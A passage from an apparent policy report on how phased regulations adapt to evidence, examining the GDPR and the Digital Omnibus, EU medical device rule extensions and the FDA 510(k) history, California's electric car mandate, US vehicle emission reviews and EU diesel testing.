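Neither route fits the four outcomes neatly, because guidelines and rulings can change what a firm has to do without changing the rule's text. The Board's work is closer to learning, since it draws on cases that authorities have handled. Judges interpret the law in the dispute before them and do not study whether it works, so a ruling can quickly settle what a rule means and still leave a badly designed rule in place.

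### The 2024 evaluation

The Commission's second evaluation, published on 25 July 2024, drew on interviews with authorities, a stakeholder group, a public call for evidence and the views of the member states. It found that enforcement had become much stronger. But stakeholders said the main obstacle to applying the law consistently was that authorities interpreted it differently. They also asked for clearer guidance on legitimate interest, scientific research and pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes. Companies reported trouble with large numbers of access requests, including some meant to gather evidence for lawsuits. Civil society groups complained that companies often answered late or incompletely.

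Some findings had barely changed in four years. Both evaluations recorded that countries set different ages at which a child can consent to online services, and nobody had proposed to harmonise them. It is too early to call this lock-in, particularly since member states consider some national variation acceptable. In 2024 the Commission wanted more support for small firms, practical guidance and consistent enforcement, but it did not ask for a new substantive law.

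### The Digital Omnibus

Sixteen months later, in November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that it said would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The data part of the package would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the older law behind cookie banners. A separate bill covers the AI Act.

Governments resisted parts of the proposed changes from the start. In late 2025 most of them did not want to reopen the GDPR but would consider specific adjustments, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers discuss way forward for simplified application*. On 11 February 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion against narrowing the definition of personal data. A Council draft of 20 February deleted the narrower definition.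 The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven mostly smaller EU countries, urged the institutions to restore it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Data that could identify someone would not always count as personal | Current definition stays |
| Pseudonymisation | Commission sets criteria through secondary legislation | New wording in the law, with advice from the Board |
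| Scientific research | Wider definition | Definition based on principles, with targeted exemptions |
| Personal data for AI | Companies may rely on legitimate interest | Same approach, with a reference to the right to object |
| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice set once, for example in the browser | No such duty, but more cookies exempt from consent |

The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describe the Council's position. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Members of Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and cookies, according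 to noyb's *Ranking* (2026), and in early October the political groups still disagreed widely.

One can reasonably argue that the omnibus responds to experience with the GDPR. The 2024 evaluation covered pseudonymisation, research, legitimate interest and burdensome access requests, and the Board had failed to deliver the guidance on research that the Commission wanted. The Council of the EU (2025) recalled that in 2023 it had found practical difficulties for companies and public bodies, especially small ones. If guidance has not solved a problem after seven years, changing the law is a natural next step.

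The critics object to both the content of the changes and how the Commission prepared them. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the Commission used a fast-track procedure meant for minor changes, without assessing the effects on fundamental rights or directly involving its data protection expert group. It also says the article on AI would let companies use almost any personal data they hold. The Council's text keeps the right to object, but noyb considers that safeguard empty because the right applies anyway. According to Rudl, the German government had wanted an impact assessment first. Without a full one from the Commission, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute did their own study. They concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights, as Turki reported on 17 November in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026).

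The critics are right that the evaluations do not settle the matter. The 2024 evaluation mostly records what companies, authorities and campaigners said about the law, which is good evidence of a problem but weaker evidence that a particular amendment would solve it. The draft law also gives another motive in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The Council of the EU's text says there that the Commission put immediate adjustments first in order to address Europe's competitiveness.

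The outcome would therefore differ by provision if the Council's version became law. New wording on pseudonymisation and research could count as evidence-based revision, because evaluators had documented the confusion and the missing guidance. The limits on access requests are harder to classify, because companies' complaints support them but civil society groups' complaints count against them. The article on AI looks like a revision without new evidence, since some companies had objected to how authorities interpreted legitimate interest but nobody had studied how a broader permission would affect the people whose data it covers.

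The dispute also conflicts with the prediction that firms that have already paid to comply with a law will defend its original design. Business federations pressed for change, while regulators and most governments defended the core of the law. Federations do not speak for every firm, and a looser definition of personal data would cut costs even for firms that had already complied. Still, the pattern fits officials protecting a rule they fought for better than it fits early compliers protecting an investment.

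EU legislators have not deferred the GDPR's original start date, and none of the omnibus changes yet has a date on which it would apply. For the problems those changes address, the learning lag had reached at least 102 months by early December 2026 and was still growing.

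## Did phased medical device rules improve with experience?

The EU planned to phase in its new medical device rules, unlike the GDPR, which bound everyone on the same day. New products would meet the rules first, and products already on sale would follow. The EU adopted two regulations on 5 April 2017. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers products such as pacemakers, hip implants and sticking plasters. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples taken from the body, such as HIV and pregnancy tests. Legislators have since changed the dates four times. The Commission proposed changing the main requirements in December 2025, but legislators have not yet done so.

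### Why the EU replaced the old rules

Three directives from the 1990s governed devices before 2017. By late 2011 they were under heavy criticism because the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone its certifier had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women. Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) traces these failures to thin clinical data, weak supervision of certifiers and poor coordination between national authorities.

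The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and diagnostic tests into classes A to D, in rising order of risk. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares compliance itself. In the higher classes, it must hire a certifier called a notified body, which audits the company's quality management and, depending on the risk, examines the technical file and the clinical evidence. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer may put the CE mark on the device and sell it anywhere in the EU.

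The 2017 regulations kept this system and tightened it. Manufacturers need more clinical evidence, and independent expert panels give opinions on notified bodies' clinical assessments of some high-risk devices. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation, which a national authority grants after an assessment that includes experts from the Commission and other countries. The stricter requirements also apply to devices already on sale. Manufacturers could sell these "legacy" devices under their old certificates for a transitional period, after which they needed new ones.

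### Four changes of date

The European Commission's *Medical Devices regulations* page lists every amendment.

| Adopted | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | MDR starts on 26 May 2021 instead of 26 May 2020 | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| 25 January 2022 | Longer, staggered transition for existing tests under the IVDR; later start for conditions on tests that hospitals make themselves | Risk of shortages |
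| 15 March 2023 | Existing devices under the MDR get until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk; no more "sell-off" deadline | Risk of shortages; no need to throw away safe stock |
| 13 June 2024 | Existing tests under the IVDR get until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029; the EU device database starts module by module | Risk of shortages; delays in building the database |

The IVDR itself still began to apply on its original date, 26 May 2022. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the risk of shortages to much stricter requirements that also covered existing devices, too little capacity among notified bodies, and manufacturers who were not ready.

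Legislators acted quickly once a deadline came close. Parliament passed the first IVDR extension under an urgent procedure, by 697 votes to 6 (Citeline, *IVDR Amending Proposal And New Transition Provisions Due To Be Formally Adopted*). Before the 2023 extension, Parliament's public health committee told the Commission that a deferral was "inevitable" and should depend on each device's risk class (Citeline, *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*).

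A statement like that could encourage firms to wait. But the 2023 law gave extra time only to devices whose makers had applied to a notified body by May 2024.

All four changes are mainly deferrals. The 2024 regulation also requires manufacturers to warn authorities before they stop supplying a device if the interruption could seriously harm patients. But the requirements for getting a certificate stayed the same across all four changes. The European Commission now describes the extensions as a short-term remedy that could not solve the structural problems.

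### Why certifiers ran short

Notified bodies needed 1,041 days on average to obtain designation under the MDR. At that speed, one that applied in the week the regulation entered into force, in May 2017, would have been designated around the end of March 2020, eight weeks before the original start date. It would then have had to certify its clients, which usually takes 13 to 24 months when the certificate covers both the product and the company's quality system. The original timetable could have worked only if designation had been much faster than it was on average.

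There were 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), published by an association of notified bodies. The European Commission gives the later figures:

| | MDR | IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies, October 2025 | 51 | 19 |
| Average time to designation | 1,041 days | 1,166 days |
| Time for the most recent designation | 745 days | 686 days |
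| Applications from manufacturers by October 2024 | 28,069 | 2,201 |
| Certificates issued by October 2024 | 10,554 | 1,273 |
| Certificates under the old directives | 25,034 | 1,551 |

The Commission calls the number of new certificates comparable to the number under the directives, which is fair for diagnostic tests, but the MDR total was only 42% of the old one. As of October 2024, notified bodies were still working on or had refused more than 17,000 MDR applications. Certification has since sped up. Team-NB's 41 members alone had issued 17,260 certificates under the two regulations by the end of 2025, compared with 11,827 from all notified bodies by October 2024, although the two surveys may not count certificates the same way. The work is concentrated, with two members issuing more than 1,000 certificates each and 33 issuing fewer than 300 each.

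Some of the delay came from manufacturers, who accounted for about half of the time that certification took. In a survey of notified bodies, 71% said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Of 1,149 refused applications, 631 were for a type of device that the notified body was not authorised to certify. These totals do not include application dates, so it is unclear which firms had waited in a queue and which had put off applying because they expected another extension.

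The five-year limit on certificates made the problem worse. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that many devices need a full reassessment at about the same time. The pandemic also made on-site audits harder.

The Commission has corrected some details without a new law. In December 2022, about 18 months after the MDR began to apply, it used a delegated act to make full reassessments of notified bodies less frequent. In April 2026 the European Commission (2026) drew up an implementing regulation, which sets uniform rules for applying an existing law. It specifies what a notified body must ask a manufacturer before quoting a price, so that fewer applications fail because they are incomplete or outside the body's scope. Both measures are small repairs to the certification procedure, but the second closely matches the refusal figures and is a good example of using evidence from the first stage.

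### What the evaluation found

The regulations require an evaluation by May 2027. Because of the difficulties, the Commission started one in 2024 and published it on 16 December 2025. It covers April 2017 to the end of 2024, with some data from 2025. The evaluators used a public consultation, written submissions, workshops, and surveys of authorities, manufacturers and notified bodies.

EU regulators had much better data on notified bodies, which certify devices, than on the devices themselves. The Commission had collected figures from these bodies since 2021. According to the European Commission's *Notified Bodies NB survey* (2025), it normally sent them a short set of questions every two months, and all 51 bodies answered the rounds in early 2025. But nobody knows how many devices are on sale in the EU. The device database, EUDAMED, was supposed to be fully working and mandatory between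 2022 and 2024, but the Commission later set 28 May 2026 as the date when four of its six modules would become mandatory. Regulators could therefore follow the industry's readiness closely but knew much less about how the rules affected patients.

The evaluators scored four of the five areas of effectiveness negatively. They found that national authorities and notified bodies still interpreted the requirements differently, which the regulations were meant to stop. The informal procedure for deciding whether a borderline product counts as a medical device took 347 days on average. Costs fell hardest on small manufacturers and on makers of devices for rare conditions (orphan devices).

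The positive score was for monitoring devices after they go on sale. Reports of serious incidents with devices rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024, and authorities checked over eight times as many product samples as before the regulations applied. No major safety crisis had occurred since the regulations came in. These are encouraging signs, but a rise in reports may mean that manufacturers report more, that devices fail more often, or both.

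The evaluators could not say whether devices had become safer, partly because many devices in use were legacy devices. They also lacked a good baseline, since most figures from the time of the directives date from 2006 to 2012. Each extension of the transitional period kept more devices under the old rules for longer, which also delayed evidence about the new rules.

The evidence on shortages is mixed. Almost 60% of healthcare professionals had faced shortages in the previous three years, and 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported them. In a 2024 survey by the industry association MedTech Europe, only 52% of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices to the MDR, and 29% planned to move none. But manufacturers who want lighter rules have a reason to report such plans. Manufacturers had to warn authorities of risky supply interruptions from January 2025, but authorities had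 received only about 40 notifications, roughly a third of them about devices without alternatives.

The evaluators concluded that they could not credibly estimate how much the regulations alone had affected device availability. However, the European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation* (2025) lists reduced availability among the results of the system's shortcomings. Both statements can be true, because the regulations may have driven some niche products off the market without a measurable effect on the total. But someone who read only the summary would think the evidence was stronger than it was.

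### The December 2025 proposal

The Commission published its proposal to amend both regulations on the same day as the evaluation. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), in *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes it as part of a wider package to improve citizens' health and make the health sector more resilient and competitive. These are the main changes:

| Subject | Current rules | Proposal |
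|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Valid for up to five years, then recertification | Normally no time limit, with periodic reviews that depend on risk |
| Clinical evidence | Narrower definition of clinical data | More kinds of data count, and more devices may rely on non-clinical data alone |
| Medium-risk devices and tests | Closer involvement of notified bodies | Less involvement |
| Risk classes | Stricter for some products | Lower for some, including reusable surgical instruments and software |
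| Less serious incidents | Manufacturer reports within 15 days | Manufacturer reports within 30 days |
| Orphan devices | No special route | Faster review, and some existing devices may stay on sale after the transition ends |

A notified body could still limit a certificate's validity in exceptional cases if it gave its reasons. The proposal would also add oversight. Experts from the Commission and other member states would help monitor notified bodies, and the European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate their work. The Commission would evaluate the regulations again five years after the changes take effect.

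Industry's case is mainly about cost and supply. The European Commission says small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the sector, and it wants to keep certification costs from making them drop devices or delay launches. It estimated savings of €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that removing the five-year limit was a key demand in a 2023 white paper from industry associations. MedTech Europe broadly supported the proposed changes to the IVDR and wanted some of them to go further, as reported in *Euro Roundup* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs.

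Testing organisations are more worried. On 3 December 2026 the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks, together with exemptions from the AI Act for devices that contain AI, could create new risks for patients. Notified bodies are not neutral, because they earn money from the checks that would disappear. But they did not oppose all reform. Team-NB's *MD/IVD targeted revision of EU rules* (2026) begins with ideas for stronger EU governance, including a central coordination office.

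The testers' argument is reasonable, because if most notified bodies find more than half of the clinical reports they receive deficient, fewer checks would leave more deficiencies undiscovered. Manufacturers could reply that the reports are often deficient because the requirements are unclear, and the evaluators did find that notified bodies interpret them differently. One could test the two explanations by comparing the reports that different notified bodies reject.

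The evidence for ending five-year certificates is also lopsided. It shows clearly that recertification takes up scarce capacity, but there is little on how often recertification uncovers a dangerous device. When the evaluation period closed at the end of 2024, only certificates issued before 2020 had reached their fifth year under the new rules, and few notified bodies held a designation that early. The Commission would therefore be removing a safeguard before seeing much of how it worked. Periodic reviews may be a good replacement, depending on how thorough they are.

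The Commission published an analysis of the simplification measures with an estimate of the savings, but it did not carry out an impact assessment. It said the measures had no viable alternatives and that an assessment was neither necessary nor appropriate "in terms of timing and efficiency". If legislators adopt the proposal, the simpler procedures and the special route for orphan devices would count as evidence-based revisions, because they respond to problems that the evaluation documented. The case for counting the lower risk classes and the looser limits on certificates is weaker, since the evidence for them is mostly about burdens.

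### Progress and the learning lag

Nine governments, including those of France and Germany, called for reform in November 2024. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, welcomed the Commission's proposal on 29 April 2026 by 191 votes to none, according to a document from the Council of the EU. In July 2026 Pharma Deutschland praised many improvements in the draft report from Parliament's health committee in *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026). RAPS reported in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, largely keeping the Commission's text with some changes. Parliament and the Council must still agree on one text before it becomes law.

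| Interval (MDR) | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding stage to recognition | 26 May 2021 | 16 December 2025 | 55 months |
| Recognition to proposal | 16 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 0 months |
| Proposal to adoption | 16 December 2025 | Not yet adopted | More than 11 months |
| Learning lag | 26 May 2021 | Not yet over | At least 66 months |

The second interval, from recognition to proposal, is zero because the Commission published its evaluation and proposal together. One could also date recognition to 23 October 2024, when Parliament passed a resolution on the urgent need to revise the MDR. The first interval would then be 41 months and the second 14 months. For the IVDR, which started a year later, the learning lag is at least 54 months.

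Slow legislative procedure explains little of the delay so far, because most of it came before legislators had a proposal to consider. Legislators also passed device legislation quickly in 2022 and 2023, when a deadline threatened supply.

### A temporary route that lasted four decades

In the United States, Congress also made special arrangements for devices already on the market. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divided devices into three classes and required makers of the riskiest, class III, to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device was safe and effective before selling it, a procedure called premarket approval. But Congress let class III types already on sale stay on the market, and let manufacturers introduce new versions through a less demanding route called 510(k), after a section of the law. Manufacturers using that route generally have to show that a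 device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, which often requires no clinical trial.

Congress meant the arrangement for class III devices to be temporary. It was to end for each type when the FDA issued a regulation requiring premarket approval, but the law set no deadline. In 1990 Congress tried to speed up the process by telling the FDA either to move each remaining type into a lower class or to set a schedule for requiring approval.

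The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in January 2009 and found that from fiscal year 2003 to 2007 the FDA had cleared 228 of 342 submissions for class III devices through the 510(k) route. These covered 24 device types. By October 2008 the FDA had moved four of them into class II, but the other 20 could still use the lighter route. FDA officials told the auditors that they intended to finish the work but gave no timetable.

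The FDA then moved faster. In April 2009 it ordered manufacturers of the remaining types to submit safety and effectiveness information. In 2012 Congress let the agency decide on each type by administrative order, which is simpler than a full regulation. In February 2016 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to apply for premarket approval by May of that year, almost exactly 40 years after the 1976 law and more than five years after the manufacturer DePuy had recalled one of these hips worldwide. In December 2019 the FDA was still deciding how to classify devices that treat anxiety, insomnia and depression by passing a weak current through the head.

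For the hips, the learning lag was about 480 months, and from the recall until 2016 the arrangement was a case of lock-in. The delay may have done little harm for other device types, since the FDA eventually moved several of them into class II, where 510(k) is the normal route. But nobody could be sure which types needed the stricter review until the FDA examined them.

The FDA's difficulties fit the slow-procedure explanation quite well. It had to write a separate rule for each device type, and it settled many of the remaining cases after 2012, when Congress simplified the process. But procedure does not explain why the FDA gave this work so little priority for decades. The lack of a deadline probably does, because the lighter route stayed open if nobody acted.

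The EU's transitional periods end on fixed dates, so legislators have had to vote each time they wanted to extend them, and officials have had to explain in public why the industry wasn't ready. Deadlines have this advantage even when legislators keep moving them. The December 2025 proposal would give up some of it for existing orphan devices. If an expert panel confirmed that a device met the criteria, its maker could keep selling it under conditions after the transition ended, much as American manufacturers could after 1976.

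## Did phased vehicle emission standards follow the evidence?

Medical device rules require manufacturers to prove something about products that mostly exist already, whereas vehicle emission rules often set a limit that few or no cars on sale can meet and give the industry several years to reach it. This approach, called technology forcing, relies on a guess about what engineers will achieve by a certain date, so it matters a good deal whether anyone checks the guess in time.

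California promised to review its electric car mandate every two years, and the US government scheduled one review partway through its greenhouse gas standards. The EU told the Commission to keep its diesel test under review but set no date.

### California's electric car mandate

Federal law lets California set stricter vehicle standards than the rest of the United States, and other states may copy them. In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air quality agency, used this power to require zero-emission cars, which in practice meant battery cars. These had to make up 2% of the cars that the seven largest carmakers offered in California from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003, when medium-sized carmakers would join. A carmaker could bank credits, buy them from a rival or pay $5,000 for each missing car. In *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle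 mandate*, Collantes and Sperling (2008) describe the requirement as a small provision in a much larger programme and report that few people found it dramatic at the time.

Staff at the California Air Resources Board were optimistic at first. Before the 1994 review, they recommended keeping the schedule and cited batteries with a range of 200 miles, according to the board's *Air Resources Board Urged to Keep "Zero-Emission" Standards on Track*. They expected electric cars to cost the same to own as petrol cars within three to five years.

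In August 1995 CARB asked four battery specialists to check whether the technology would be ready. The panel visited nine manufacturers, gathered written information from eleven others and reported that December. It found that lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries would be available in 1998, but that carmakers did not believe they could sell enough cars with them. Better types, such as nickel-metal hydride, could reach commercial production in 2000 or 2001 if nothing went wrong. (Vergis and Mehta, in *Technology Innovation and Policy*, put the panel's estimate at another 15 years, but CARB's own documents consistently give 2000 or 2001.)

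According to the California Air Resources Board's *1998 Zero-Emission Vehicle Biennial Program Review* (1998), the panel also described a standoff between battery makers and carmakers. Battery makers would build large factories only after carmakers had committed to buy, and a factory would then take two years. Carmakers were reluctant to commit to new models until better batteries became widely available.

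### Why CARB dropped the early years

In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) removed the requirements for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% requirement for 2003. It feared that short-range cars would disappoint their first buyers and set the programme back by much more than five years, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking*. The 2003 target was meant to keep pressure on carmakers, while the delay would give at least one better battery time to reach the market.

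Critics thought the industry had simply won. The Los Angeles Times article *A Major Shock on the Electric-Car Front* had already reported speculation that the governor's administration would give way to the car and oil companies. In *CARB Staff Proposal Repeals ZEV Mandate* (1996), a conservation group complained that the new arrangement relied on trusting carmakers that had never made a cleaner car voluntarily.

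The panel's findings justify a delay better than they justify dropping the requirement to zero. CARB estimated that a 5% requirement would mean about 50,000 cars in 2001, so 2% would have meant about 20,000 a year. The carmakers had told CARB confidentially that they could build more than 14,000 a year from 1998, so a requirement of about 1.4% would have been within their stated capacity. One commenter asked CARB to soften the mandate instead of repealing its first five years.

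CARB replied that the problem was uncertain demand for the cars, not capacity. That was fair, but the evidence on demand was weak. The panel members were battery experts, and on sales they repeated the views of carmakers, who had an obvious reason to be pessimistic.

The firms that had prepared for 1998 lost the most from the change. CARB conceded that some businesses counting on the mandate might fail, and said it could not use regulation to prop up marginal ones.

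### What the agreements supplied

In return for the delay, the seven carmakers signed agreements with CARB to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide, which would make up for the lost emission cuts by 2010. They also agreed to put a test fleet of electric cars with better batteries on California's roads between 1998 and 2000.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) counted that fleet as 3,750 credits, not 3,750 cars. A car whose battery stored 50 watt-hours per kilogram earned one credit, and a car whose battery stored 60 earned two. At two credits each, that is 1,875 cars, which matches the figure of more than 1,800 in CARB's *Updated Informative Digest* on the 2003 changes. By the end of 1997 Honda had earned 198 credits, almost two fifths of its share, by placing 104 cars. The test fleet was about 3% of the roughly 60,000 cars that the original rule would have required over the same three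 years.

The fleet was small, but it worked as a pilot phase and produced much better evidence than CARB had in 1996. A second panel reported in June 2000, by which time carmakers had put more than 1,400 cars with advanced batteries on the road. In *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles*, Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur (2000) found that the batteries performed well and that the nickel-metal hydride type could probably last the life of a car. But a typical car could travel only 75 to 100 miles on a charge, and the batteries would cost $9,500 to $13,000 per car at the volumes needed for 2003. The panel thought a breakthrough on cost was unlikely for the next six to eight years.

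These findings also show how far off the earlier estimates were. In 1998 CARB's staff expected nickel-metal hydride batteries to cost $250 per kilowatt-hour by 2003. The panel thought that price possible only if factories made about 100,000 packs a year, but staff expected the mandate to require about 22,000 cars in 2003. According to *ARB Staff Report Concludes Electric Vehicle Costs Are Significantly Higher* (Cooper, 2000), a statement from the carmakers' trade association, staff put the extra cost of an electric car at about $1,350 in 1990. By 2000 they estimated $7,500 for a small city car and more than $20,000 for one that could use a motorway.

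### The changes of 1998, 2001 and 2003

The carmakers had to supply test cars until 2000, and the agreements also required them to report every two years on how they would meet the 2003 target. CARB's 1998 review found that all the carmakers were vague about their plans. In December 1996, the Los Angeles Times article *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* reported that many observers already assumed CARB would remove or weaken the 10% target too.

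They were right, as the next three changes show.

| Change | What CARB did | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | Let very clean petrol cars earn partial credits, which could cover 6 of the 10 percentage points | A wish to give carmakers more flexibility |
| January 2001 | Let hybrids and similar cars cover 2 of the remaining 4 points, and gave extra credits for early electric cars | The second battery panel and a staff review of costs |
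| April 2003 | Restarted the percentages in 2005, removed fuel economy from the credit formula, and added an option based on fuel cell cars | A court injunction, and little progress on battery costs |

CARB first resisted the 2001 change. In September 2000, when it already had the second panel's bleak figures, it voted to keep the mandate. It had received about 75,000 letters in support, according to the California Air Resources Board's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. But it also told staff to deal with the high costs, and four months later it relaxed the mandate. The new version was looser in the short term but stricter later, since the overall target would rise to 16% by 2018 and would cover most minivans and sport utility vehicles.

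General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued CARB in January 2002 because it had based some of its hybrid credits on fuel economy, which only the federal government may regulate. Hybrids were optional, but the judge found that the alternatives cost so much more that carmakers were in effect forced to build hybrids. In June 2002 he barred CARB from enforcing the 2001 changes for the 2003 and 2004 model years. CARB decided that the programme could not move ahead under such uncertainty, so it rewrote the credits rather than wait for its appeal, and the parties ended the litigation.

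The fuel cell option in the 2003 version required few cars at first. If every large carmaker chose it, together they would need to build 250 fuel cell cars by 2008, rising in steps to 50,000 for 2015 to 2017. CARB was also shifting its expectations from one unready technology to another, and it acknowledged that forecasts for fuel cells had become less certain.

### Did the reviews follow the technology or the industry?

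The direction of changes to California's zero-emission vehicle mandate mostly followed the technology. In 1994, CARB staff expected electric cars to reach a range of 200 miles, but six years later those on the road had a range of 100 miles or less. CARB was right to doubt the original schedule, and in September 2000 it rejected the carmakers' case against the whole mandate.

Industry pressure is easier to see in how far CARB relaxed the rule. The 1996 deal reduced the legal requirement to nothing, and CARB negotiated its terms with the seven firms it regulated. Collantes and Sperling found a strong culture of independence at CARB, but the governor appoints its members and can replace them at any time. CARB also depended on carmakers for information about demand and never had a good independent estimate. In 2000 carmakers cited the few leases they had signed, while campaigners cited waiting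 lists. Staff called demand the hardest question to answer, partly because so few cars had been available.

By the definitions used here, the 1996 change was a deferral, because it postponed the first binding year in response to evidence about readiness. The 2001 change was an evidence-based revision. The 1998 change is a weaker example of one, because CARB's evidence mainly concerned batteries and the change concerned petrol cars, although CARB had helped pay for a study of emissions over the whole fuel cycle to inform the credits. The 2003 change was mixed, because litigation forced part of it.

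If the test fleet of January 1998 counts as the first binding stage, the learning lag lasted about 75 months, until the rewritten rule took effect in March 2004. The injunction accounts for the last 21 months.

PPIC, a Californian research institute, concluded from a 2007 study that tying the mandate to a single technology and then changing it sent businesses uncertain signals. Still, the original target seems to have encouraged research even though it never took effect in that form. Vergis and Mehta report that US patents on electric vehicles were falling slightly before 1991, then rose by an average of 20 a year from 1992 to 1998. They add that Japan and France were also supporting electric cars at the time, so the increase cannot be credited to the mandate alone.

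### A scheduled review meets a change of government

In 2012 EPA and the federal highway safety agency jointly set US greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards for cars built from 2017 to 2025. Because nobody could be sure what would be feasible so far ahead, EPA committed to decide by 1 April 2018 whether its limits for 2022 to 2025 were still appropriate, and to coordinate that work with the highway safety agency. This came close to planned adaptation because it combined a scheduled review with a programme of technical studies.

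EPA finished its review early. Three weeks after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, it proposed to keep the limits. It refused requests for more time to comment, and on 12 January 2017 it confirmed the limits as "feasible, practical and appropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). JD Supra's *EPA Confirms Vehicle Emission Standards* notes that this was less than two weeks after comments closed and eight days before Trump took office. EPA said its technical work suggested the limits could be tighter, but it left them unchanged to give carmakers certainty, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Carbon pollution standards for cars and light trucks to remain unchanged*.

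The early decision was meant to be hard to undo, but it lasted 15 months. EPA's new leaders objected in the *Notice of Intention to Reconsider the Final Determination of the Mid-Term Evaluation* that their predecessors had not coordinated with the highway safety agency as promised. EPA (2018) withdrew the decision that April, saying that it relied on outdated information and that the limits might be too strict. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to review the withdrawal because it did not yet change anyone's legal duties.

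The rules then changed with each administration. In 2020 EPA cut the required yearly improvement from about 5% to about 1.5%, so the limits it had reviewed never applied as written. In 2021, under President Biden, it tightened the limits for 2023 to 2026, and in 2024 it set stricter ones for 2027 to 2032.

On 12 February 2026 EPA removed the greenhouse gas standards by rescinding its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, which had given it the legal basis to regulate them. The repeal took effect on 20 April and did not cover standards for traditional air pollutants (Jones 2026, *EPA Endangerment Rescission Rewrites Vehicle Rules*). Massachusetts, California and other states went to court in March, and environmental and health groups challenged EPA's procedure in June (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). The states' case was still pending on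 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

One can defend the 2018 reversal as learning, since petrol had become cheaper than EPA expected in 2012 and more buyers were choosing large vehicles. But two teams at the same agency studied much the same subject 15 months apart, and one thought the limits might be too loose while the other thought they might be too strict. The repeal looks more clearly like a revision without new evidence, because it removed the legal basis for the standards without a review of how well they had worked.

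The review's deadline fell 14 months into the next presidential term, which gave the outgoing officials a reason to hurry. In their rush they skipped the coordination they had promised, giving their successors the first argument for reopening the decision. A deadline in 2015 or 2016 would have avoided the rush, though a determined government could still have rewritten the rule later.

### Europe's diesel limits and the laboratory test

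Europe tightened its limits in stages, called Euro 3, Euro 4 and so on. Each stage allowed diesel cars to emit less nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs and help to form smog. But a new model only had to meet the limit in a laboratory, where it ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of gentle acceleration at a mild temperature. Engineers could tune an engine to meet the limit in that test while emitting much more under other conditions.

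In 2017 the German Environment Agency estimated average emissions on German roads in all seasons:

| Standard | First applied | Limit (mg per km) | Average on the road (mg per km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 250 | 674 | 2.7 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 180 | 906 | 5.0 |
| Euro 6, before on-road testing | 2014 | 80 | 507 | 6.3 |

Between Euro 4 and Euro 5, the NOx limit for diesel cars fell by 28%, but their emissions on the road rose by about a third. Tightening the limit did little good because the test used to enforce it was flawed.

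Officials knew about the gap between laboratory and road emissions long before the public did. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and national authorities had been aware of it since at least 2004 or 2005. The 2007 law that set the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits directed the Commission to consider portable measuring equipment. In 2011 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published road tests of twelve cars fitted with this equipment. The Euro 5 diesels emitted about 620 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on average, more than three times their limit.

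The Commission set up a working group on road testing in January 2011. Part of the delay that followed is understandable, because a test that decides whether a car may be sold has to be fair and repeatable, and traffic, hills and weather vary. But the EU required on-road checks for new types of lorry engine from the end of 2012, so the technique was available. National experts approved a test procedure for cars in May 2015 without setting a limit that cars had to meet.

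### Volkswagen and on-road testing

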